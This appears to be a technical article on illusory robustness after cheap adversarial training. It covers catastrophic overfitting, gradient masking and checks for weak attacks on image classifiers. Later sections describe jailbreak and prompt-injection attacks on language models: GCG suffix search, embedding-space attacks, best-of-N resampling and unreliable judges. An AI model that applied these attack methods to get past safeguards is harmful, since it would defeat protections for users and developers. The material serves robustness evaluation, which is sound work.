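# Detecting illusory robustness after cheap adversarial training

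## How cheap adversarial training produces robustness that is not real

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model resistant to attack by attacking it while it trains. It grew out of work on image classifiers. Someone who knows how a classifier works can change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier puts it in the wrong class, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. During adversarial training, a program keeps creating such examples from the training images to fool the current version of the model, and the model learns to classify them correctly.

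Strong attacks are slow, and running one at every training step can make training take many times more compute. Using a faster, weaker attack avoids most of that extra computation. The resulting model is sometimes robust, but at other times it has learned to resist only the attack used in training. It then scores well when tested with that attack, but a stronger attack reduces its score to zero. Such robustness is illusory because it comes from the weakness of the training attack.

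Most of what researchers know about telling real robustness from illusory robustness comes from image classifiers. Developers also train language models against their own kinds of attacks, so the same question arises there, though it is less clearly defined.

### The training problem and its price

The standard statement of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the image. The loss L is a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. S is the set of changes open to the attacker. Adversarial training then looks for

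min over θ of 𝔼 [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights for which even that change does little harm.

The set S and the attacker's access to the model make up the threat model. A common choice lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most ε = 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so S is a box in 3,072 dimensions. If a trainer could solve the inner maximum exactly, a low value would guarantee that no change in the box could raise the loss very far. Nobody can do this for networks of useful size, so training relies on approximations, and false robustness starts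 with the choice of approximation.

The cheapest one in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, whether the loss rises or falls as that value increases, and how fast. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel value by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model such as logistic regression, this is the exact solution: it shifts the model's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest harmful shift possible within the box. For a neural network, the rule assumes that the loss keeps rising in a roughly straight line to the edge of the box. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this to work. On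 MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training on FGSM examples cut one network's error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but both rates were measured on FGSM examples, the same attack used in training.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes a more careful search. It takes k small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

The clip operation moves any value outside the box back to its edge. The search usually starts at a random point in the box, and an evaluator can repeat it from several starting points and keep the worst result for the model. The number in PGD-7 or PGD-50 is the number of steps.

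Training time depends largely on how many gradients each method computes. In each pass over the data (an epoch), ordinary training computes one gradient per image to update the weights. FGSM training computes a second to build the attack, and PGD-7 training computes eight, seven for the attack and one for the weights. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 25.36 seconds with FGSM and 104.94 seconds with PGD-7. A third method, "free" adversarial training, uses a single gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update, and took 13.08 seconds. The times for free, FGSM and PGD-7 training are in a ratio of almost exactly 1 : 2 : 8, which matches their gradient counts. Without modern speed-ups, the public PGD-7 training code of Mądry and colleagues took about 83 hours on the same hardware, which makes a single-step attack appealing.

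### How a single-step attack stops working

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD. Wong and colleagues later described how this happens during training and named it catastrophic overfitting. The model is reasonably robust for a number of epochs. Then its accuracy under PGD falls to about zero within an epoch or two, even though it still resists the attack used in training.

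The word "overfitting" can mislead here because it usually means that a model has memorized its training data and does worse on new data. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Around epoch 13, its accuracy under PGD collapsed while its accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The model had overfitted to FGSM, so testing it with FGSM on held-out images would not have revealed the collapse.

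Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, can rise while robustness collapses. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches around the collapse. Between two neighboring saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also measured the cosine of the angle between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. From then on the training attack did nothing useful, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which accounts for its better clean accuracy.

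A loss in one dimension is enough to see how a long step can miss what short steps find. Let d be the distance moved along the gradient direction, from d = 0 at the original image to d = 1 at the edge of what the threat model allows. Suppose the loss along this line is

0.2 + 8d(1 − d)

and the model makes an error wherever the loss exceeds 0.69. (With two classes, 0.69 is the loss at which the probability of the correct class drops to one half.) At d = 0 the loss is 0.2 and its slope is 8, so the gradient correctly indicates that moving away from the image raises the loss. FGSM takes the full step and lands at d = 1. If the loss were a straight line it would now stand at 8.2. It stands at 0.2, exactly where it started, and the model classifies the image correctly. An attack with steps of 0.25 arrives first at d = 0.25, where the loss is 1.7 and the model already fails, and then at d = 0.5,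 where the loss peaks at 2.2. There the slope is zero and the search stops. Errors fill the whole stretch from about d = 0.07 to d = 0.93, some 87% of the line, and the full step jumps over all of it.

The weight update depends on the loss at d = 1, since that is the only altered image the attack supplies. The loss there is already as low as on the clean image, so nothing in the update pushes down the hump in between or moves the model out of this state.

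Real networks develop humps of this kind. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli scaled the FGSM change to different fractions of its full length and measured accuracy at each. Before the collapse, larger changes lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length and rose as the change approached full length. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same condition as a distorted decision boundary, where the model appears robust at the maximum change but fails at smaller ones.

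But the one-dimensional picture is incomplete. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined the collapse batch by batch and found an intermediate stage in which PGD accuracy was already falling to zero while FGSM steps of every length had become harmless. The hump along the FGSM direction appeared only later. During the intermediate stage, the errors must have lain off that line, in directions that a search reaches only by recomputing its gradient along the way, so shortening the single step would not have found them.

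### Why a failed attack proves little

In both situations, the model's gradient no longer leads the attack to errors that exist, a problem known as gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish masking that a designer builds in, for instance by putting a non-differentiable operation in front of the classifier, from masking that arises during training. Catastrophic overfitting is of the second kind and can happen without anyone intending it.

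Masking is always relative to an attack. In the example, an attack that takes one full step misses the errors, but one that takes steps of 0.25 finds them. If the loss stayed flat near the image and rose only further out, short steps would miss the errors too, because the gradient at the start would be zero. Pan's collapsed network came close to this. Its measured accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while its accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from its starting point, so an attack with several steps can still be too weak.

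The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. True robustness is the share of inputs for which no allowed change causes an error. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness because some inputs may survive only because the attack searched badly. A better attack can only lower the best available bound. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network, which Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

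Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the gap into a formula. Let L(θ) be the true adversarial risk, the average loss at the worst allowed change, and let L̂(θ, f) be the average loss at the changes that a particular attack f finds. Their difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

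The obscurity cannot be negative, because no attack can find a loss higher than the worst case. On the line in the example, the obscurity to FGSM is 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0, and the obscurity to steps of 0.25 is zero. The formula also shows why cheap adversarial training is risky. Training lowers L̂, which equals the true risk minus the obscurity, so L̂ can fall because the model becomes more robust or because it becomes more obscure to the training attack. The training loss alone is not enough to tell which happened.

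Using many attacks narrows the gap between the measured error rate and the true worst case, but doesn't close it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommended combining attacks input by input, so that a model gets credit for an input only if every attack fails on it. Even then, the resulting error rate is a lower bound on the true worst case. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work.

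### The same cheap attack can also succeed

In 2020, Wong and colleagues showed that a small change makes FGSM strong enough for adversarial training, after several years in which it was considered too weak. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying the starting point and length of the single step, and tested every model with PGD-50 and ten random restarts.

| Start and length of the FGSM step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
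|---|---|---|
| Zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Start from the previous batch's change, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The zero-start and random-start models with the 8/255 step differ by 0.14 points in clean accuracy, and training either took about 12 minutes. One has no robustness and the other has nearly as much as the slower methods deliver: PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in 68.8 minutes. (Wong and colleagues could also rescue part of the failing runs by stopping them before the collapse.)

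Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training examples. When FGSM starts from zero, it changes each pixel value by exactly −ε, 0 or +ε, so, they argue, the network becomes robust only to changes of those sizes. A random start adds intermediate changes. A step of 16/255 removes them again, because it is twice ε and moves every pixel value to the limit of ±ε wherever it started. When they ran PGD on a collapsed model, the successful changes tended to lie between zero and that limit, which is consistent with their explanation.

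Lack of variety in the perturbations cannot fully explain the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that FGSM from a zero start avoids collapse at ε = 8/255 if the step is 5/255 or shorter, even though the perturbations are just as uniform. They cite a competing account from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in which random starts help because they make the average perturbation smaller. Random starts also don't always prevent collapse. With the step equal to ε, they extended the safe range from 5/255 to 8/255 in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, but the collapse returned beyond that. The step of 1.25 times ε that had worked best for Wong and colleagues failed at ε = 8/255 under a different learning-rate schedule.

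For small networks on MNIST, Wong and colleagues checked whether the robustness was real by using proof instead of another attack. They used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method, to determine for each digit whether any change of up to 0.1 per pixel would cause an error. The FGSM-trained model was provably correct on 96.8% of digits and the PGD-trained model on 96.7%. PGD attacks had put the FGSM-trained model's accuracy at 97.53%, so in this case the upper bound from attacks was less than one point too high. The method could not handle changes of 0.3 on the same networks, or networks trained on larger datasets, so evaluators must still rely on attacks in those cases.

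Single-step training has since improved. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same architecture and training conditions, then tested them with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks that counts an input as robust only if all four fail. On CIFAR-10, two single-step methods, LIET and NuAT, reached 49.99% and 50.10% robust accuracy. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% but took more than twice as long.

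A good method does not guarantee that a given model is robust. NuAT, which did well on CIFAR-10, scored only 10.20% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, against 19.77% for PGD training with weight averaging. Another single-step method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is consistent with two sound models and one that collapsed. Wong and colleagues had seen a similarly large spread on MNIST with an older randomized version of FGSM, whose robust accuracy over ten runs averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points. Because the same method can produce a sound or a collapsed model depending on the random seed, evidence of robustness has to come from testing the finished model.

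### Attacks on language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, and attackers try to get around the refusals. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model to get output that the developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, a third party targets the user by planting instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, so that the model leaks data or takes actions the user never asked for.

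Evaluators report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wants. A low ASR, like high robust accuracy, makes a defense look good, but a stronger attack can raise the ASR.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known automated attack, appends a short string of tokens to a request and improves the string in steps. At each step it uses the model's gradients to pick promising replacement tokens, tries a batch of candidates, and keeps the best one. The harmfulness of a reply isn't differentiable, so GCG maximizes a stand-in, typically the probability that the reply opens with words of agreement. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a string of 20 tokens.

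An embedding-space attack directly alters the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, instead of substituting tokens. Small gradient steps then work much as they do on pixels. However, the attacker needs the model's weights, and the altered vectors may not correspond to any text a person could type. A successful attack shows that the model can still produce the output, but not that a prompt exists that would elicit it.

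Searching for adversarial inputs is harder in text than in images. Tokens are discrete, so an attack cannot move gradually from one word to another, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a substitution. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the resulting optimization as extremely inefficient and close to random search. PGD is reasonably dependable on images, so its failure to find an attack is some evidence of robustness. GCG's failure on text is weaker evidence, even when nothing is wrong with the model's gradients.

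There is also no agreed limit on what the attacker may do. The 8/255 limit makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the input, so turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog would not be an attack. A rule against harmful output is supposed to hold for every input, so the attacker may use any text, including long conversations and invented scenarios. Rando and colleagues point out that some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. Without a shared limit, two evaluations may not be measuring the same thing. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of tokens open to attack as an example of a small difference in set-up that can change results considerably.

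An image classifier ordinarily gives the same answer to the same image, but a language model usually chooses its tokens at random from a probability distribution, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. If a prompt works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. The same model can therefore have an ASR of 1% per attempt and 63% per attacker, so the number of tries is part of the threat model.

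Evaluators can also err in deciding whether an attack succeeded. For an image, they compare two labels. For a reply, they use a judge, which may be a simple rule or another language model, to decide whether the text is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several ways in which judges fail. Many count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. Some can themselves be attacked. A defense that filters output with a model similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same cases. On images, every measured success is real, so the measured ASR is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. With a fallible judge, the measured ASR can be above or below the rate at which the attack really succeeded, and someone has to read the replies to find out. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

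Finally, skilled people regularly break language models where automated attacks have failed, at least in the comparisons that Rando and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues draw on. This differs from image classifiers, where people can't find adversarial pixels by intuition and automated attacks outperformed them long ago. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants alongside their automated attacks. Together, these defeated 12 published defenses, most with an ASR above 90%, although the majority of those defenses had originally reported rates near zero.

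## Comparing single-step and multi-step attacks on a finished model

The simplest check on a finished classifier is to run FGSM and PGD on the same test images, with the same limit on how much each image can be changed, and compare the two robust accuracies. Developers have to repeat this check for every model they train, even when they reuse a recipe. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an FGSM recipe that collapsed on only one of three random seeds.

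### Reading the gap in either direction

PGD searches the same box as FGSM more thoroughly, so it should find at least as many errors, and on a sound model it finds somewhat more. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares a sound network with a collapsed one. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more collapsed networks, some of them on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

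| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, CIFAR-10 (He and colleagues) | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| Collapsed, CIFAR-10 (He and colleagues) | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| Collapsed, CIFAR-10 (Zhao and colleagues) | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |
| Collapsed, CIFAR-100 (Zhao and colleagues) | 39.40% | 47.41% | 0.00% |

The sound network has a gap of 8.5 points, similar to that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. In the collapsed networks, FGSM fails but PGD produces errors on nearly every image, so these networks are not robust, whatever the reason for FGSM's failure.

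If accuracy is higher under PGD than under FGSM, PGD has missed errors that a single step found. Either the search is stuck or the code contains a mistake, so the PGD score is not a useful estimate of robustness. When both scores are high and close together, the comparison cannot show whether the model is robust, because both attacks follow the model's own gradient and fail if it is useless throughout the box of allowed perturbations.

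The multi-step attack also has to be stronger than the one used in training. He et al. found that training with PGD can collapse too if the attack takes few steps or large ones, so the useful comparison for such a model is between the training attack and a longer PGD run. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw a different kind of collapse when they trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that adjusts the length of each change to just cross the estimated decision boundary. The training attack failed because its changes had become too short. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero as usual, but longer changes still did more harm than shorter ones, so a search for the hump that FGSM training leaves behind would have missed this collapse.

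An attack's average success rate can hide its failures on individual images. Suppose PGD breaks 60 of 100 images and FGSM breaks 50, but five of those 50 survive PGD. PGD has the higher success rate, as expected, yet it missed errors on five images that it could have found. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defenses, therefore recommends comparing attacks image by image.

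Developers sometimes argue that it is harmless for single-step attacks to beat multi-step ones. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of a defense called Sabre, includes a reply from Sabre's developers, who argued that multi-step attacks would do better than single-step ones if the attacks altered only inputs that the model still classified correctly. An attack that keeps changing an input after causing an error can end at a correctly classified point. Saving each error when the attack finds it prevents this. If single-step attacks still do better after that change, the developers' explanation is wrong.

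Accuracy records only whether a prediction changed. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the Euclidean distance between a network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts to probabilities, on the FGSM and PGD-7 versions of the same images. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, this distance stayed small until the collapse and then rose steeply. The collapse came around epoch 30 with a zero start and epoch 180 with a random start. Under PGD-7 training, the distance remained stable. The change was harder to see on MNIST.

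This distance has no natural threshold, since a network could double all its logits without changing any prediction. It also rose only after the collapse had begun, so it could not be used to predict the collapse. Xie and colleagues later added the distance to the training loss, which prevented the collapse in their experiments. Training then reduces the distance directly, so a small distance is weaker evidence of robustness in those models.

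### Why an attack can raise accuracy

Two of the collapsed networks in the table classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had reported the same pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A model trained with FGSM was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 88.7% accurate on FGSM images altered by up to 8/255.

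They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the direction of the change depends on that label. A single step makes this dependence a simple, predictable pattern that the network can learn to recognize. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified the altered image correctly when the attack used the true label but wrongly when it did not.

The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with a single step toward the class that the network considered least likely, an attack that doesn't require the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at 8/255. But the networks were still not robust. Under a multi-step version of the same attack, a network trained this way had only 3.0% accuracy at 8/255, hardly better than the 1.8% of a network without adversarial training. Accuracy above the clean level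 therefore shows that the attack is defective, but a model with accuracy below that level may still not be robust. The collapsed CIFAR-10 network, with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM, is another example.

The attack's use of true labels may not fully explain why a model can score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect when the attack did not use true labels. The paper attributes this to gradients at the clean and altered images becoming slightly negatively correlated for some perturbation sizes, so that a step meant to raise the loss lowers it.

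He and colleagues tested whether a collapsed network predicts the label from the change. They assigned each CIFAR-10 image a random label, computed the FGSM change for that label, and checked whether the network then predicted it. A network that used only the picture would match the random label 10% of the time, and less often under attack. After the collapse, networks trained with a limit of 8/255 matched it up to about 40% of the time. Networks trained with a limit of 16/255 matched it more than 90% of the time, so their predictions depended almost entirely on the change rather than the picture.

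The collapsed network's accuracy under FGSM depended heavily on one of the 64 channels in its first layer, each of which responds to a particular kind of local pattern. When He and colleagues removed the channel whose responses varied most, accuracy under FGSM dropped from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4 points. The same operation lowered a sound network's accuracy under FGSM by only 2.6 points.

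Zhao and colleagues liken this to a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images. The network then assigns a chosen class to any image with the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. They argue that when FGSM attacks a collapsed network, the change it makes to an image contains a trigger for the correct class, which the network processes along a separate internal path. A trigger should also work on images other than the one it came from. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that after a collapse, label information from certain images did carry over to others and made the network much more likely to predict the intended label.

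To look for triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushed individual perturbations away from that average. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, this prevented the collapse, and final accuracy under PGD-10 was 33.99% instead of zero. They also tried a standard treatment for backdoors, fine-tuning on clean images for one epoch after a collapse. All three runs were stable at the end, with 34.35% accuracy under PGD-10, although they warn that collapse tends to return after such repairs.

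In a further experiment, collapsed networks had more weights far from their layer's average, and penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse. The same penalty helped with "unlearnable" data, in which every training image has an added class-specific pattern that networks learn instead of the content. The penalty raised accuracy on clean images from 10.05% to 86.48% with patterns of up to 6/255, but accuracy reached only 46.57% at 8/255.

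These successes support the backdoor account only indirectly, because methods based on other explanations also prevent collapse. Two of Zhao and colleagues' own measurements fit the account less well. First, the FGSM directions for different classes formed separate groups before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards, although a strong class trigger should have kept them apart. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign of the separate path. Second, they acknowledge that triggers make up only a small part of the change under one of their two training methods.

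The collapsed CIFAR-100 network's accuracy rose from 39.40% on clean images to 52.36% when Zhao and colleagues added only the random starting noise, which contains no information about the label. FGSM produced a smaller rise. The network had trained on altered images throughout, so part of its apparent gain under attack may just reflect its poor accuracy on unaltered ones. The random-label test of He and colleagues avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that collapsed networks infer labels from the adversarial perturbation.

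### Five signs that the attack is failing

PGD easily exposes a collapsed network, provided the attack works. If the model's accuracy under PGD is high, the evaluator has to find out whether the model is robust or the attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues list five observations that should make an evaluator suspect that the attack is failing.

| Observation | Why a working attack should not produce it | What it indicates |
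|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats a multi-step attack | The multi-step attack searches the same set more thoroughly | The multi-step search is probably stuck at a local peak of the loss |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | The model's gradients are misleading the white-box attack |
| An attack without any limit succeeds on fewer than 100% of images | The attacker could replace the image entirely | The attack is badly suited to the model or contains a mistake |
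| Random sampling finds errors where a gradient attack finds none | Following the gradient should be far more efficient than guessing | The gradient search is overlooking errors inside the allowed set |
| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | The larger set contains the smaller one | The search gets worse as the set grows, or was failing already |

Catastrophic overfitting need not produce any of these signs when the evaluator uses PGD. PGD causes more errors than FGSM, as expected, and succeeds on almost every input. If FGSM is the only attack, the last sign can appear, because short FGSM steps cause more errors on a collapsed network than full-length steps do.

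The signs come from work on defenses that had also appeared robust to multi-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also noted that the original evaluation of PGD training by Mądry and colleagues had included tests for all five signs.

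Signs of gradient masking can conflict on the same model. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) studied small MNIST networks trained with differential privacy, which protects training data by clipping gradients and adding noise to them. In three networks, this left most gradients at zero and the rest extremely large. PGD's success rate leveled off even as the allowed change grew. A black-box attack that used only the predicted labels succeeded on between 80.7% and 95.3% of images, compared with 19.1% at the same limit on a network of the same design with ordinary training. Yet a different gradient-based attack succeeded on every image when the change was unlimited, so passing that test does not rule out masking.

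Random sampling has a similar weakness. Finding an adversarial example this way is informative, but failing to find one is weak evidence of robustness, because even hundreds of thousands of random points cover almost none of the box around an image. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case of masked gradients, and a defense can pass all five tests and still fail against an attack designed for it.

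### More steps, smaller steps, restarts and larger limits

A PGD score also depends on the attack's number of steps and starting point. The usual test is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls. One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed CIFAR-10 networks kept 11.40% accuracy under PGD-10, 6.75% under PGD-20 and 3.74% under PGD-50, but only 0.08% under AutoAttack. An evaluator who stopped at ten steps would have concluded that it had some robustness. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 can be expected to need up to 100 or even 1,000 steps of 1/255.

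Step length and step count need adjusting together, because an attack with shorter steps needs more of them to cross the box. The guide suggests plotting the loss on a single image after every step. If the loss repeatedly drops, the steps may be too long, and shorter ones may let it rise steadily.

Restarts can find errors that extra steps do not. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack went up to 100 steps. By the doubling test, the attack had converged. But an outside evaluator who combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts reduced accuracy to 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

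An attack's success rate can also level off because the attack is stuck. On some of the networks that Boenisch and colleagues trained, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. Doubling the number of steps would have made no difference, yet those networks were among the easiest to break with the black-box attack. Convergence tests can show that a search ended too early, but not that it found the worst allowed change.

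The final test is to raise the limit on pixel changes until accuracy reaches zero. If an attacker can change every pixel value by half the full brightness range, any image can be turned a uniform gray, and no classifier can do better than guess. An attack that still leaves accuracy high at that limit is broken. The full curve of accuracy against the limit is more informative than its endpoint, because if accuracy rises anywhere along the curve, the attack did worse when it was allowed larger changes.

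All these tests are harder to interpret when the model behaves randomly. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a randomized classifier that can decline to classify an image. If an evaluator runs it often enough on a single clean image, it will probably decline at least once. An evaluator who keeps the worst result of many attacks would count that as a successful attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends first fixing the random choices and confirming that the attack works, then gradually restoring the randomness.

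### Success against effort in language models

For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a plot of attack success rate against effort, which can be measured in optimization steps, sampled replies or conversation turns.

Effort in a GCG attack is measured in optimization steps. GCG has no real counterpart to FGSM, because one substitution changes only one token and does not take the attack to the edge of the allowed set. If the evaluator saves every success, the ASR cannot fall as the run gets longer. An ASR that is still rising at the end depends on where the evaluator stopped. If the ASR has leveled off, GCG's objective helps to explain why. If the objective is still improving, the attack needs more steps. If the model is already likely to open with words of agreement but the ASR is low, the model may be agreeing at first and then refusing, and the attack needs a different objective.

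Searches over tokens are so unreliable that even a flat GCG curve is weak evidence. If people then break a defense that GCG could not, the model's gradients may be masked, as such a black-box success would suggest on an image classifier, or the automated search may have been weak. Running the same attack with the same budget on an undefended version of the model helps separate these explanations. If GCG fails there too, its failure on the defended model is no evidence for the defense. If GCG succeeds only on the undefended version while people break both, the defense probably stops GCG without removing the underlying weakness.

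The second kind of effort is repeated sampling. In best-of-N sampling, an attacker sends a request N times, often with small random alterations, and needs only one reply to succeed. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent try, the expected ASR is

ASR(N) = 1 − average over i of (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

A single-try test cannot distinguish between the two models in this example, which both have an ASR of 1% on one try. In the first, every request has a 1% chance of success. In the second, half the requests have a 2% chance and the rest never succeed. After 100 tries, the first model's ASR is 63% and the second's is 43%. After 1,000 tries, the first is close to 100%, while the second levels off at 50% because that model reliably refuses the other half of the requests.

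Sampling also multiplies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its replies, independently. After 500 tries, the evaluator has a 92% chance of recording at least one false success for any given request. As a control, the evaluator can send the unaltered request the same number of times and have the same judge assess the replies. Only success above the rate in this control can be due to the attack.

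Adding conversation turns enlarges the set of allowed inputs, so it is closer to raising ε than to adding PGD steps. If the attacker may stop at any turn, a ten-turn attack includes every one-turn attack, so its ASR should be at least as high. A lower ASR would suggest that the multi-turn attacker is searching badly, just as a drop in success at a larger ε does for image attacks. A higher ASR may come from the larger set of inputs or from a better search, and an evaluator can separate the two by giving the one-turn attacker the same total number of queries.

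An unlimited attack on an accurate image classifier is a test that should always succeed, because the attacker can turn a cat picture into a dog picture and the classifier will then change its answer. An unlimited embedding-space attack on a language model has no such guarantee, even though the attacker can adjust more numbers. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, 20 free token positions give the attacker 81,920 numbers to adjust, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack can still fail to produce a particular harmful reply, because the model may lack the knowledge or a filter outside it may block the text.

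The choice of target determines what the test can establish. If the attacker optimizes for an exact text, success shows that the attack code and gradients work, but the attacker has supplied the content. If the attacker optimizes only for the opening words, any correct, detailed harmful instructions that follow come from the model.

If an embedding-space attack fails to produce the harmful target, the evaluator should check the attack before crediting the defense. One check is to run the same attack on the undefended model, and another is to try to force a harmless text of the same length from the defended one. If either check fails, the likely causes are a mistake in the code, a poor step size or unusable gradients. If both succeed, the search works in general and something specific to the harmful content is blocking it. The cause could be missing knowledge, a filter, or training that has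 made that target hard to reach by gradient, and the evaluator cannot tell which from this attack alone.

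## Measuring multi-step attack accuracy during training

Testing during training can expose a collapse while there is still time to act, before the developer has paid for the whole run. Before training, the developer sets aside some images that the model will never train on. At regular intervals, the training program runs PGD on those images and records the model's accuracy. If accuracy drops by more than a chosen amount, the program stops, returns to earlier weights, or switches to a stronger training attack.

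The check takes little computation compared with multi-step training. An epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images takes about 98,000 gradient computations. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images once per epoch adds 10,000, whereas training with PGD-7 instead of FGSM would take 392,000. A smaller held-out set needs less computation but gives a noisier estimate. If the true robust accuracy is 45%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 4.4 points with a single batch of 128.

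### Stopping when accuracy drops

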